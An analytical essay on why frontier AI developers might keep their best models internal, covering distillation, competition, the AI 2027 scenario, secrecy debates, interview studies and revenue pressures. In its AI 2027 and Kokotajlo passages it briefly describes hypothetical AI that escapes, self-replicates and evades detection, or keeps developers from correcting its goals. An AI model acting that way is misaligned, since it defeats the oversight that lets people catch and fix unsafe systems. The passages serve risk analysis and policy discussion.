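Rivals can learn from a model without training on it. Once one developer shows that an approach works, others know that an attempt to reproduce it will probably succeed. Epoch AI gives two examples. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers followed within months, some with far less training compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 used about a tenth as much as o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative.

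OpenAI had hidden o1's chain of thought from the start. Rivals still followed quickly, which suggests that hiding it protected OpenAI only briefly, although they may have obtained some of it anyway and some were probably already working on similar ideas. The most useful information may have been that the approach worked, which OpenAI could have concealed only by keeping quiet about o1.

There is less evidence that a release makes rivals try harder. After DeepSeek published R1's weights, several Chinese developers released open models too, and Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models, citing DeepSeek as one reason. This shows that a release can change rivals' strategy, but not that it makes them spend more on research. Stix and colleagues suggest that developers might stop releasing advanced systems, or information about them, to "cool" the race. Secrecy could also speed up the race,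 since a company that suspects its rival of hiding a breakthrough has a strong reason to hurry.

### Refusing rivals without refusing everyone

Anthropic kept Claude from OpenAI without withdrawing it from the market. A developer that turns away only its rivals still collects revenue from all its other customers. Keeping a model from rivals is therefore a reason to withhold it from everyone only if the developer can't refuse rivals individually.

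A developer that sells a general-purpose model can't easily refuse to serve only its rivals. A request to debug training code looks much the same whether it comes from a competitor, a university or a bank building a fraud detector. The developer could train the model to refuse all such requests, but would then lose legitimate customers. Competitors can also buy through resellers or open accounts under false names. Even if the developer restricts who may buy the model, rivals can still hear what it can do.

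| What rivals gain from a release | If the developer refuses only rivals | If it withholds the model but announces it | If it withholds the model secretly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool for their own research | Less, unless they buy through others | Nothing | Nothing |
| Outputs for distillation | Fewer, unless they use false accounts | None | None |
| Knowledge of what is possible | As much as before | Some, from the announcement | None until news leaks |
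| A reason to try harder | As much as before | Possibly as much as before | Little, unless they suspect a lead |

OpenAI's dispute over the coding tool Cursor shows that refusing a rival can be difficult. SpaceX, which had already absorbed xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX wanted a coding agent to compete with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and had been training a model jointly with Cursor. On 28 August, OpenAI announced that it would end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November and supply no future ones, including Astra. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, and cited Musk's admission about xAI.

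OpenAI's withdrawal from Cursor would also have weakened a competing product, though OpenAI didn't give competition as a reason. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that the withdrawal made access to models "a competitive instrument". A developer may keep a model from a competitor both to prevent distillation and to protect its market position, since distillation is itself a way to compete.

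The cut-off would have denied SpaceX little. Cursor's chief executive said OpenAI's models served about 5 percent of Cursor's user traffic, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Users could also have kept using the models in Cursor with their own API keys, or through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services. Cursor also had other models to build on. It had based its Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*.

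OpenAI eventually dropped its plan to cut off Cursor. It extended the November deadline and then, on 2 December, announced a new agreement with SpaceX, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, kept its access and gained Astra, while SpaceX accepted stronger protections on the use of the models and their outputs. 송 (2026) reports in *오픈AI, 8월 통보한 그록 빌드 차단 철회…GPT-6 아스트라·솔 6.2 계속 쓴다* that OpenAI said technical progress by both companies' teams had made it possible to keep its models in the tool. That progress may have included the improved defences against distillation that OpenAI had published less than two weeks earlier. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays a guess by the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted more revenue before its stock-market listing. OpenAI agreed to sell its flagship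 through a company that was building a competing model and that it had recently called untrustworthy.

### Winner takes all

A developer might give up the revenue from such deals if the stakes became high enough. Stix and colleagues argue that the first company to build artificial general intelligence may gain an advantage that its competitors can never overcome. Second place would then be worth little, and even slight help to a rival could badly hurt a company's chances. A company in such a race might release no highly capable system until it had a "champion".

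A winner-takes-all market can arise in two ways, and only one favours withholding. In the other, high fixed costs and low running costs let the leader serve a large market cheaply and leave little for the company in second place, but the leader has to sell its model widely to win this way. Stix and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report, which gives GPT-4 as an example of this cost structure. The model cost an estimated $40 million to train, but answering a query was thought to cost only a few cents.

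A developer has more reason to withhold its best model if the first company to automate its research will win. Stix and colleagues imagine a company expanding from hundreds of human researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. Its lead might then grow with each generation of models.

Even so, faster progress doesn't automatically lengthen a lead in time. If a follower reaches each level of capability three months after the leader and then advances from it as quickly as the leader did, it stays three months behind, however sharply progress accelerates. But the gap in capability grows, just as the gap between a developer's internal and public models grows when progress speeds up and the release schedule stays the same.

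Whether a three-month lead is enough to win depends on what the leader can do in that time. It might sign contracts for most of the available chips, or find a method that followers couldn't discover for themselves. If it gains nothing lasting, followers reach the same point three months later.

### The comparison with trading firms

Even without a race to general intelligence, an AI developer could profit from secrecy for the same reason a trading firm does. Suppose a firm has found a way to spot underpriced shares. If a second firm learns the method, both rush to buy, the price rises sooner, and they have less profit to divide. If total profit is inversely proportional to the number of firms, a method that earns one firm $100 earns two firms $50 between them, or $25 each. Four firms would get about $6 each. Similarly, a developer could earn more by using its best model itself, in research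 or even in trading, than by selling it to others who would use it for the same purpose.

However, most customers don't use AI to compete for a fixed prize. A hospital that writes software with Claude doesn't make Claude less useful to a bank. Almost anyone who would buy a trading firm's method would trade on it, but an AI developer can charge millions of people who will never build a rival model.

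AI research falls somewhere between trading and ordinary software work. When two developers discover the same training method, both get better models, and each loses only the advantage it would have had over the other. That loss is serious if they are competing for the same customers or racing for a decisive lead. It matters less when demand exceeds what either can supply, as Anthropic told investors it did for its own models.

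### Would rivals catch up anyway?

If a leading developer sells every new model, automating its research may not keep it ahead. Suppose it uses one model to build a second, and the second to build a third. A follower that can rent the third can start work on a fourth without having paid for the research behind the earlier ones. The follower would have spent much less than the leader and might even finish the fourth model first.

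This objection to the idea that self-improvement secures a lead is also an argument for withholding. The leader can deny the follower its shortcut by keeping the third model internal or by releasing only a weaker one. It must also stop anyone from stealing the weights, which would give the follower the same shortcut.

Copying a leader's models helps a follower less if the follower has few chips. Epoch AI points out that even a company that understood a rival's innovations on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model that used them, while the leader kept advancing. Followers also have much to work out for themselves. Final training runs take up only a small part of research compute at MiniMax and Z.ai, even though both can study the leaders' models. Epoch AI concludes that distillation and imitation make up for some of a tenfold disadvantage in compute, but probably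 not all of it.

Open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by a roughly constant time on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. If their developers have kept pace mainly by distilling the closed models, withholding those models would make them fall further behind. Epoch AI thinks the main reason is that the gap in compute hasn't changed much, in which case withholding would have a smaller effect. It also expects leaders to increasingly speed up their own research with AI, and they could then pull ahead even if the compute gap stays the same.

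Withholding a model also doesn't stop knowledge from spreading when researchers talk to one another or change employers. Leaders benefit from this too, since they can hire from followers and read their papers.

A single developer has even less power to hold rivals back when others have comparable models. Stix and colleagues cite an Anthropic employee's claim that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022. Anthropic kept it internal, but OpenAI released ChatGPT six months later, so Anthropic's restraint could not keep such a model off the market for longer than that.

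Suppose three developers have models of roughly equal strength. If only one withholds its model, followers can buy from the other two, so the first developer loses its sales and denies its rivals almost nothing. If all three withhold, followers do suffer, but each of the three could then make a great deal of money by becoming the only seller. All three share the benefit of holding followers back, but each bears the full cost of its own lost sales. Withholding a model to hold rivals back is therefore worthwhile only if a developer has a model clearly better than any other or an understanding with its closest competitors.

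### Compulsory sharing

If much of the reward for building a research tool comes from keeping it from rivals, a rule that forces developers to share would reduce that reward. One proposed rule, "internal model transparency," would require a developer that deploys a model internally to let researchers at competing developers use it too.

In the proposal's main example, Google DeepMind has the best model for scientific research and Anthropic has the best one for coding. Without sharing, Anthropic can use its coding model to build a science model that beats DeepMind's. Under the sharing rule, DeepMind can use Anthropic's coding model too, and combine it with things it doesn't have to share, such as better data on scientific work. DeepMind then ends up with the better science model, even though Anthropic paid for the coding model. Developers that foresaw this would rather let someone else pay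 for coding ability, so all of them would invest less in it, and AI research automation would slow down without any direct limit on research.

The argument is sound but incomplete, because keeping a model from rivals is only part of what a developer gains from building it. In the earlier example, sharing the model would eliminate the developer's six-month gain over its rivals, but the developer would still do its own research twice as fast as it would without the model. Coding models also earn a lot of money from ordinary customers, so Anthropic would have good reason to keep improving Claude's coding even if DeepMind benefited.

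Sharing could also speed up AI progress at first, because developers that had fallen behind would get better tools. With more companies near the frontier, a later slowdown would be harder to agree on. The companies with the most chips would benefit most from a shared model, since they could run more experiments with it. If the rule covered only US developers, Chinese companies could keep automating their research without having to share.

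Enforcement would be difficult too. A developer could charge competitors a prohibitive price or give them a weaker version of the model, and regulators would need considerable technical skill to tell the versions apart. The developer could also dispute when the duty to share began. Anthropic has provisionally used snapshots of a model while still training it. A developer could use a series of such snapshots for months of research and claim that it had not yet deployed anything.

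## What do scenario writers and AI researchers expect?

Many of the forecasters and AI researchers who have made predictions expect developers to withhold their best models for longer once AI can automate AI research. Most of the predictions date from 2025, before developers held back several models in 2026. Even on today's release schedule, faster research would widen the gap between developers' internal and public models, and recent rates of progress suggest by how much.

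### A wider gap on the same schedule

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score has recently risen by about 15 points a year. At that rate, a public model four months behind the internal one scores 5 points lower. If automation tripled the pace, the same four-month lag would mean a 15-point gap. That is close to the 17-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched 13 months apart. A developer's staff could then be working with the equivalent of Astra while customers still had the equivalent of GPT-5.

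The developer would have to cut the lag from four months to 40 days to keep the gap at 5 points. Automation might speed up some pre-release work, such as fixing the faults that testers find. It would be less help to outside evaluators who need several weeks with a model, and no help to a developer that is waiting for chips to serve customers.

In a discussion of the 2025 essay *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, its author points out that if capabilities accelerate but models come out as often as before, progress will look fairly smooth inside AI companies and sudden to everyone else. If progress became three times as fast and releases stayed four months apart, each new model would be 15 points better than the last instead of 5.

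### The releases in *AI 2027*

A developer may also change what it releases as research speeds up, as the fictional company OpenBrain does in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his team wrote the scenario as their best guess in April 2025 at how AI would develop. OpenBrain starts 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals and concentrates on models that help with AI research.

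The scenario measures that help as a speedup in algorithmic progress, meaning finding better ways to turn compute into capable models. A speedup of 1.5 means OpenBrain achieves in one week what would take it a week and a half without AI. The figure accounts for the time researchers spend waiting for experiments.

| Model | Speedup | What OpenBrain does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-1, late 2025 | 1.5, later 2 | Uses it internally, then releases it in early 2026 |
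| Agent-1-mini, late 2026 | Not stated | Releases it |
| Agent-2, January 2027 | 3 | Withholds it |
| Agent-3, March 2027 | 4, rising to 10 by June | Withholds it, but allied governments get limited access in August |
| Agent-3-mini, July 2027 | Not stated | Releases it |
| Agent-4, September 2027 | 50 | Runs 300,000 copies on its own research |

OpenBrain releases Agent-1 because several competitors now sell models as good as its existing public one. In late 2026, when they again seem to be catching up, it releases Agent-1-mini, which costs a tenth as much as Agent-1.

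The policy changes with Agent-2, which OpenBrain doesn't release. The company's stated reason is its safety team's finding that the model, if it escaped, might be able to hack into other servers, copy itself onto them and avoid detection. Kokotajlo and colleagues put "dangers" and "responsibly" in quotation marks, and add that the company in fact wants to concentrate on its own research. The only people who know everything Agent-2 can do are OpenBrain's leaders and security staff, the team that works on the model, a few dozen US officials, and Chinese spies, who steal the weights in February. Keeping the model off the market slows OpenBrain's commercial rivals but doesn't stop a government that can break into its servers.

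OpenBrain also keeps Agent-3 internal. Because the model has no outside users, staff put less work into preventing misuse and more into checking whether it has goals of its own. OpenBrain had promised to share models with Britain's AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) before deployment, but it interprets this as external deployment only, so the institute learns nothing about Agent-3.

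AI 2027 describes a scenario in which trailing US companies release models in July 2027 that come close to what OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain wins back the market without selling its best model by releasing Agent-3-mini, which is weaker than Agent-3 and ten times cheaper, but still better than a typical OpenBrain employee.

*AI 2027* shows no releases from OpenBrain between late 2026 and July 2027, although Kokotajlo and colleagues write in a footnote that they expect more frequent releases in practice. If each speedup in the table lasts until the next one begins, OpenBrain makes 28 months' worth of algorithmic progress between January and July 2027. The scenario attributes about half of normal AI progress to algorithms and half to additional compute, which keeps growing at its usual rate. OpenBrain therefore makes about 17 months' worth of overall progress in those six months.

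These release decisions are the least testable part of the scenario. Its supplements give numerical forecasts of compute and of how quickly capabilities improve, but the writers used their judgement to decide how OpenBrain would behave, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They say their uncertainty grows substantially after 2026, and 2027 could plausibly unfold about five times more slowly or more quickly.

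### How the scenario has compared with events

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the AI 2027 scenario with what had happened by the end of 2025 and found that, on the quantities they could measure, progress ran at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. In the scenario, AI goes during 2027 from fully automating coding to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best person at every cognitive task. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They also expected growth in training compute and research staff to slow, so they moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

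Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading also suggests that developers had less reason to withhold models in 2025 than the scenario assumed. They put the lead among the top US companies at zero to two months, compared with three to nine in the scenario. In the scenario, OpenBrain can keep Agent-2 to itself for half a year because its rivals need that long to offer something close. A company with a two-month lead would have to release its model within about two months or lose customers, unless its rivals were also withholding theirs.

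Revenue had grown slightly faster than predicted, with OpenAI's annualised revenue reaching about $20 billion against a forecast of $18 billion, so a company would give up a little more by not selling its best models. AI had sped up research less than predicted, mainly because the forecasters had overestimated how much it was already helping in early 2025. That shortfall may have narrowed since, given how quickly Anthropic's internal use of Claude grew in 2026.

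In the scenario, OpenBrain first withholds a model as too dangerous in January 2027. Anthropic gave a similar reason for restricting Mythos Preview nine months earlier, in April 2026, when its main rivals were much closer behind than OpenBrain's are in the story.

### Could a developer keep the whole thing secret?

A developer can withhold a model and still disclose that it exists. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers the more extreme case in which a company hides that its AI systems are rapidly improving their successors.

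The essay gives several reasons a company might keep its best models to itself. A company that used them mainly for research would care less about consumers. Its government might see a decisive advantage over other countries and impose the secrecy of a military project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast such a government-run effort in 2024. A company might also hide its progress to avoid government control, or because it feared that public panic over lost jobs or catastrophic risks could lead the government to force it to slow down. Tighter security against theft of the model weights would also limit what outsiders learn. Finally, news of an intelligence explosion might make rivals race harder.

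Some of these motives conflict, since one company hides its work from the public on behalf of the government, while another hides its work from the government as well.

The essay then lists five objections:

- Training powerful models may require interactions with many customers.
- Foreign intelligence services would probably find out anyway, which weakens a government's case for a covert project.
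- Employees could leak the news or blow the whistle.
- A company can't easily hide huge data centres and their power supply.
- A company that builds in public finds it much easier to raise money.

The author thinks all five are reasonable and none is decisive, but doesn't answer the first two in any detail. On leaks, the author argues that a workforce of mostly AI systems would keep a secret more easily than a large human staff. A genuine warning might also fail to convince anyone, because the public has heard so many exaggerated claims about AI. Outsiders can see data centres but not what the chips inside are doing. A site that serves chatbots looks much like one that runs automated researchers, and most of the construction would be finished before the explosion began. If the explosion lasted only a few months, society might not notice in time to react.

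The author's central guess is that an intelligence explosion would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion, though anything from $70 million to $2 trillion seems plausible. Private investors have financed projects of this size, such as the $54 billion Gorgon gas project in Australia, and OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025. A secretive company could also raise money by selling weaker models, or by giving limited access to an industry that earns a great deal from each skilled worker, such as quantitative finance.

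This answer is less convincing than it looks. OpenAI raised its $40 billion after launching one of the most popular products in history, so the example shows what a company can raise when it releases its products to the public. Costs have also risen. OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026 alone are about $50 billion, so $100 billion would last two years at that rate.

One commenter doubted that a developer would gain so much from having the best model, because cheap models can do much of the work that expensive ones do. If several companies have similarly capable models, each has less to gain from a slightly better one and so less reason to keep it to itself.

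The author considers a secret intelligence explosion "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning". Someone could agree and still think that developers will probably withhold their best models, because they can do so without the concealment that makes secrecy difficult. So far, developers have been fairly open about models they withhold. Anthropic, for example, announced Mythos Preview about six weeks after it began using the model internally, and it publishes estimates of how much of its research Claude leads.

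### The case against secrecy

Kokotajlo thinks secrecy is more likely than the essay does, and he thinks it would be disastrous. He made the case in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, which his research group, the AI Futures Project, published soon after *AI 2027*. At the time, he guessed that a new capability typically existed for 3 to 9 months before its developer announced it. He expects that if a project builds artificial general intelligence, its leaders will keep it secret for longer, while using it to create more powerful systems. They would fear a public backlash, rivals speeding up and enemies who might shut them down.

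But he expects them to tell the White House. A president who first heard about the project from a whistleblower might shut it down. One who already knew about it and had agreed to help protect it from China would be more likely to regard the whistleblower as a traitor.

Kokotajlo's first concern is safety. Only a few dozen people would judge whether the most powerful AI systems were trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. He compares this with the Manhattan Project, where some physicists worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere but could settle the matter with calculations. He expects AI developers to face arguments with equally high stakes and to have far less theory to help them. If they trusted a system with the wrong goals, it might prevent them from noticing and correcting the mistake.

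Kokotajlo's second concern applies even if the AI does exactly what its developers want. The same small group would hold unprecedented power over everyone else, and could use the AI to take control of the government. Kokotajlo once thought the best protection was for responsible people to build such AI first. He now believes that even they would be tempted to abuse their position.

He also no longer thinks that announcing a breakthrough would make rivals race harder, because he now expects them to race about as hard as they can anyway. He expects the Chinese government to find out about a breakthrough whether or not it is announced, and notes that the Manhattan Project was hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

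A developer could follow all of Kokotajlo's advice and still never sell its best model. He proposes that companies publish their best internal results once their models reach certain scores. They would also publish their reasons for believing that their systems are safe, invite comments, and let their own staff criticise those reasons in public. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to every model still in internal use, but the public would get none, so this would count as a restricted release.

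The main objection is that these measures would help a developer's competitors. US companies probably can't spy on one another as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so they would learn much more from disclosure than China would. Published results would help rivals choose which research to pursue and persuade investors to fund it. Kokotajlo claims that rivals are already racing at full effort, but disclosure could still give them better ideas to work on.

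Giving 10,000 researchers access might also allow distillation. If about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil a reasoning model such as DeepSeek's R1, each researcher would need to pass on only 400,000, roughly the length of three or four novels. Few would do so deliberately, and developers could limit each person's use, watch for suspicious patterns and hide the model's reasoning. But a researcher seriously looking for flaws may need far more than 400,000 tokens, so a limit low enough to rule out distillation could also prevent useful research.

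If only one company adopted the measures, it would help its rivals while they kept their own results secret. A rule for all companies would spread that disadvantage, though leaders would still lose more than followers. The effect on safety depends on whether a leader would use its advantage to proceed more carefully or to go faster.

### What AI researchers told interviewers

The predictions above come mostly from people who work on AI risk professionally. Field and colleagues put similar questions to a broader group in August and September 2025. They invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed to an interview of 40 to 60 minutes. Of these, seven worked at frontier developers, four used to, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits.

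The interviewers asked whether organisations would deploy AI systems that could significantly accelerate AI research or keep them internal. Of the twenty people who gave a clear answer, ten expected internal use, four expected public release, and six gave more complicated answers. Three of those six thought it would depend on the company, since Meta, for example, had a more open culture than OpenAI.

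Field and colleagues also counted how many interviews mentioned each reason.

| Expected result | Reason | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Keeping an advantage over competitors | 12 |
| Internal use | Limited compute | 10 |
| Internal use | Security, or stopping capabilities from spreading | 6 |
| Public release | Need for revenue and investment | 10 |
| Public release | Government intervention | 7 |
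| Public release | Business model and company culture | 6 |
| Public release | Valuable uses outside the company | 4 |
| Public release | Knowledge would spread anyway | 3 |

The two most common reasons given for internal use were competition and compute, which are also the central premises of the argument for withholding. The most common reason given against it was money. A startup founder thought people overrated the chance of secrecy because "holding a model back is expensive" and companies have to show investors that revenue is growing.

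Ten interviewees mentioned this pressure to release models publicly, but only four interviewees expected public release, so at least six of the ten did not clearly predict it. Similarly, at least two of the twelve who mentioned competitive advantage did not predict internal use. The interviewees largely agreed about which pressures mattered but disagreed about which were stronger.

Government intervention might not lead to public release. One researcher imagined the FBI raiding a company that kept its best model to itself. Others expected the authorities to require evaluations, transparency or access for government agencies. A company could meet all of those requirements without releasing its model to the public.

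Valuable outside uses came up in four interviews. In one, a researcher at a frontier developer said that AI companies know far less about every other field than they do about AI, so they would gain more by trading with specialists than by trying to automate other industries themselves. This fits Erdil and Barnett's view that most of AI's value lies in the wider economy.

### How much weight the interviews can bear

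According to the study's abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expected AI systems with advanced coding or research abilities to be increasingly reserved for internal use by AI companies or governments, a higher figure than the results section gives. Field and colleagues don't explain the difference. The abstract describes a looser prediction, since a model could be "increasingly reserved" without being fully internal, and use by governments counts too. Even so, adding all six participants with complicated answers to the ten who expected internal use gives only 16. It is safer to cite the figure of half of those who gave a clear answer, because the results section shows where it comes from.

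Neither figure measures what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues looked for people who had written or thought about AI systems that improve themselves, and found ten of the 25 interviewees through professional contacts and recommendations from earlier interviewees. They tried to include people with contrary views and make no claim about a consensus. About one in seven of those invited took part, and people who find the subject important were probably more willing to spend an hour being interviewed about it.

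The way the team classified answers adds further uncertainty. The lead author alone developed the categories of reasons, so nobody measured whether a second reader would have counted the reasons the same way. To sort answers into internal, public and complicated, the team used Claude to read each transcript and assign a position. With only 20 clear answers, moving two people from one group to another changes each group's share by 10 percentage points.

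The question also covered a wide range of models, because the study defined the relevant systems as those "able to meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models". Developers already sell models that do this. OpenAI's staff, for example, were using Claude Code, a public product, during the summer of the interviews. People who predicted internal use presumably had much more capable systems in mind, but the study doesn't establish how much more capable, so later releases can't easily prove them wrong.

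The interviews are also not fully independent of the scenarios. The interview guide put the question of whether participants had read *AI 2027* before the questions about release, and included a summary for those who hadn't. The summary didn't mention withholding, but participants who had read the scenario knew that OpenBrain withholds Agent-2 from the public.

The current and former employees of frontier developers deserve particular attention because they may know how their companies' leaders think. Those at the companies said they regularly discussed self-improving AI and that their leaders encouraged this. Academics were more sceptical that progress would become explosive, and some participants suspected that companies exaggerate their capabilities to please investors. People who doubt that AI will greatly speed up research have less reason to expect companies to withhold their models,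 so the answers about release partly reflect disagreement about the speedup.

These expectations may also reflect American conditions. A professor in China described Chinese AI companies as focused on applications and making money. That is one person's impression, but if it is right, Chinese developers would be less interested in saving their best models for research, and their releases would put pressure on any US company that kept its best models to itself.

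### Why the experts disagree

Toner and colleagues found a similar division at their workshop in July 2025. Participants agreed that frontier developers already use their newest models for research before release, and most expected this use to grow. They disagreed about how far automation would go. The workshop report describes four possible patterns with different implications for withholding models.

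In the first scenario, which Toner and colleagues call an explosion, research might eventually run 10, 100 or even 1,000 times as fast as it would with people alone. A developer has the strongest reason to withhold its best models in this scenario, because a lead of a few months would amount to an enormous amount of progress.

In the second pattern, a fizzle, AI automates research, but each discovery is harder to make than the last, and capabilities level off. Followers would then soon catch up with the leader's best model, so the leader would gain little by keeping it off the market.

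In the third pattern, the tasks AI can't speed up, such as slow experiments, limit how much it can speed up research overall. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. A model that brought research close to the limit would be well worth protecting. But a rival with a slightly worse model would face the same limit, so the best model would offer less of an advantage over the second best.

In the fourth, the "expanding pie", researchers keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Progress could still be very fast, but people would remain central to it. A developer would then have to keep attracting good researchers, which is easier for a company with a well-known product.

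Participants also disagreed about whether an AI system that excels at AI research would be equally good at other work. Some assumed it would be. Others thought that most fields would require expensive data collection and much trial and error. If the second group is right, a new research model would at first be worth much more to its developer than to customers, and the developer would lose few sales by withholding it. If skill carries over easily, customers would immediately pay a great deal for the model, and a developer that withheld it would forgo that revenue.

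More evidence may not settle these disputes, because both sides can explain away results that seem to count against them. When a model fails at something simple, such as operating a mouse and keyboard, someone who expects fast progress can blame poor software tools that will soon improve. When AI automates another research task, someone who expects slow progress can reply that it was one of the easy ones. A developer's executives therefore have to decide whether to withhold a model before anyone knows which side is right.

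Toner and colleagues suggest tracking the gap between the models that companies use for research and those they release. They expect a company to keep its best model to itself for longer if automated research becomes important to its competitive position, and they consider the gap one of the easier indicators to collect. A forecaster interviewed by Field and colleagues said that widespread internal-only use of very advanced systems would be a sign of rapidly accelerating progress. But slow safety testing or a shortage of chips can also delay a release. To identify the cause, outsiders would also need to know what share of the company's compute was used to run the model for research during the delay.

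## How do revenue and fundraising push towards release?

Frontier developers pay for research with money from customers and investors, and investors base their investment partly on sales. A developer that stops selling may therefore do more research this year and much less the next. The formula for dividing chips between customers and research included only what a sale earns today, so it understated the value of serving customers.

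### The financing loop

Suppose a developer has $10 billion worth of compute this year. It uses $2 billion of that to serve customers and the rest for research. The customers pay it $10 billion, and because of these sales, investors put in another $20 billion, so the developer has $30 billion to spend on compute next year. If it had sold nothing, it could have done a quarter more research this year, but next year it would have had only its savings to spend.

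In this example, each dollar of sales brings in three dollars for future compute. Under the earlier formula, with research worth four times as much as sales, customers got 1/(1 + 4) of the compute, or 20 percent. Counting each dollar of sales as three raises their share to 3/(3 + 4), or about 43 percent. If each dollar counted as four, customers would get 50 percent, the same share as before automation made research more valuable.

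Anthropic's history suggests that three is not too high. The company had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Its revenue from the start of 2023 until then adds up to about $21 billion, based on the figures in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. So investors had put in more than six dollars for every dollar that customers paid. But this is an average, and one more dollar of sales would not necessarily have attracted another six. Investors care about future sales, and some would have backed the company's researchers whatever it was selling at the time. The company also has to give investors shares or repay them.

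OpenAI likewise spends heavily on users who pay nothing. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI, cites press reports implying that OpenAI spent around $4 billion in 2025 on serving free ChatGPT users. Some of them will later subscribe or look at advertisements, and a large audience also helps with fundraising.

The loop gives a developer a reason to give customers more compute, but not necessarily its best model. If customers and investors were content with last year's model, the developer could keep earning and raising money while withholding everything newer. The pressure to release therefore depends on how quickly sales fall when a developer has nothing new to offer.

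### What the two companies earn and owe

Anthropic had to publish its accounts to sell shares to the public. US rules require an independent auditor to check the annual accounts in a prospectus, but not the interim ones, so Anthropic's figures for 2025 are more reliable than those for 2026. OpenAI is still private, and estimates of its finances rely on its own statements and press reports.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
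|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | $4.59 billion (audited) | About $13.1 billion (press reports) |
| Run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) | About $68 billion, from the third quarter of 2026 (interim) | Over $20 billion at the end of 2025 (company statement) |
| Operating loss in 2025 | $8.06 billion (audited) | About $11 billion before marketing and administration (estimate) |
| Compute commitments | $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute (interim) | About $50 billion for 2026 alone (estimate) |
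| Funding | $141.1 billion by June 2026 and about $105 billion in November (interim and press reports) | $40 billion in a single round in March 2025 (press reports) |

A growing company's run rate can be far above what it has earned. Anthropic's run rate is almost twice its revenue over the twelve months to September 2026, which Zvi puts at $35 billion.

Anthropic's reported net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 is also misleading, because $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge on financial instruments that investors can convert into shares. As the company's value rose, so did the estimated value of what it owed these investors. The operating loss was only $693 million, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI*. Compute and infrastructure cost 55 percent of revenue, down from 201 percent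 a year earlier. Customers were by then paying for nearly all of Anthropic's current research, and it needed investors mainly to expand. OpenAI was in a weaker position because its losses deepened, according to Mint.

Anthropic's commitments for its planned expansion total $895.4 billion, about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter pace. This includes at least $114.5 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft, which Anthropic largely has to pay however much capacity it uses. From early 2027, it can cancel other deals with 90 days' notice, including one with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion. The total leaves out a further $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments, according to the National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*.

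If Anthropic stopped selling, these contracts would still supply it with chips for research, but it would lose its main way of paying for them. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay for what they use, and many of them can leave at any time. Anthropic told investors that slower growth could strain its liquidity and raise the risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

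### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, and they began trading on the Nasdaq the next day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*. They opened at $111.50, which valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion, then fell to around $99. Anthropic expected about $79.4 billion from the offering. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported that the company raised another $26 billion privately from suppliers and partners including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft.

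Anthropic told prospective shareholders that new models drive usage, and therefore revenue. It called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development" (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). More than 80 percent of its revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old (Yeni Şafak, *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*). That percentage overstates how much revenue depends on new models, because customers often switch to the latest version. Many would have kept paying for the old one, at least for a while, if Anthropic had released nothing.

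Anthropic also warned in its prospectus that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less careful rivals. It said it may misjudge whether a model is safe to release. A prospectus lists every risk that a shareholder might sue over, so these warnings don't show how likely Anthropic is to delay a model or how much a delay would cost.

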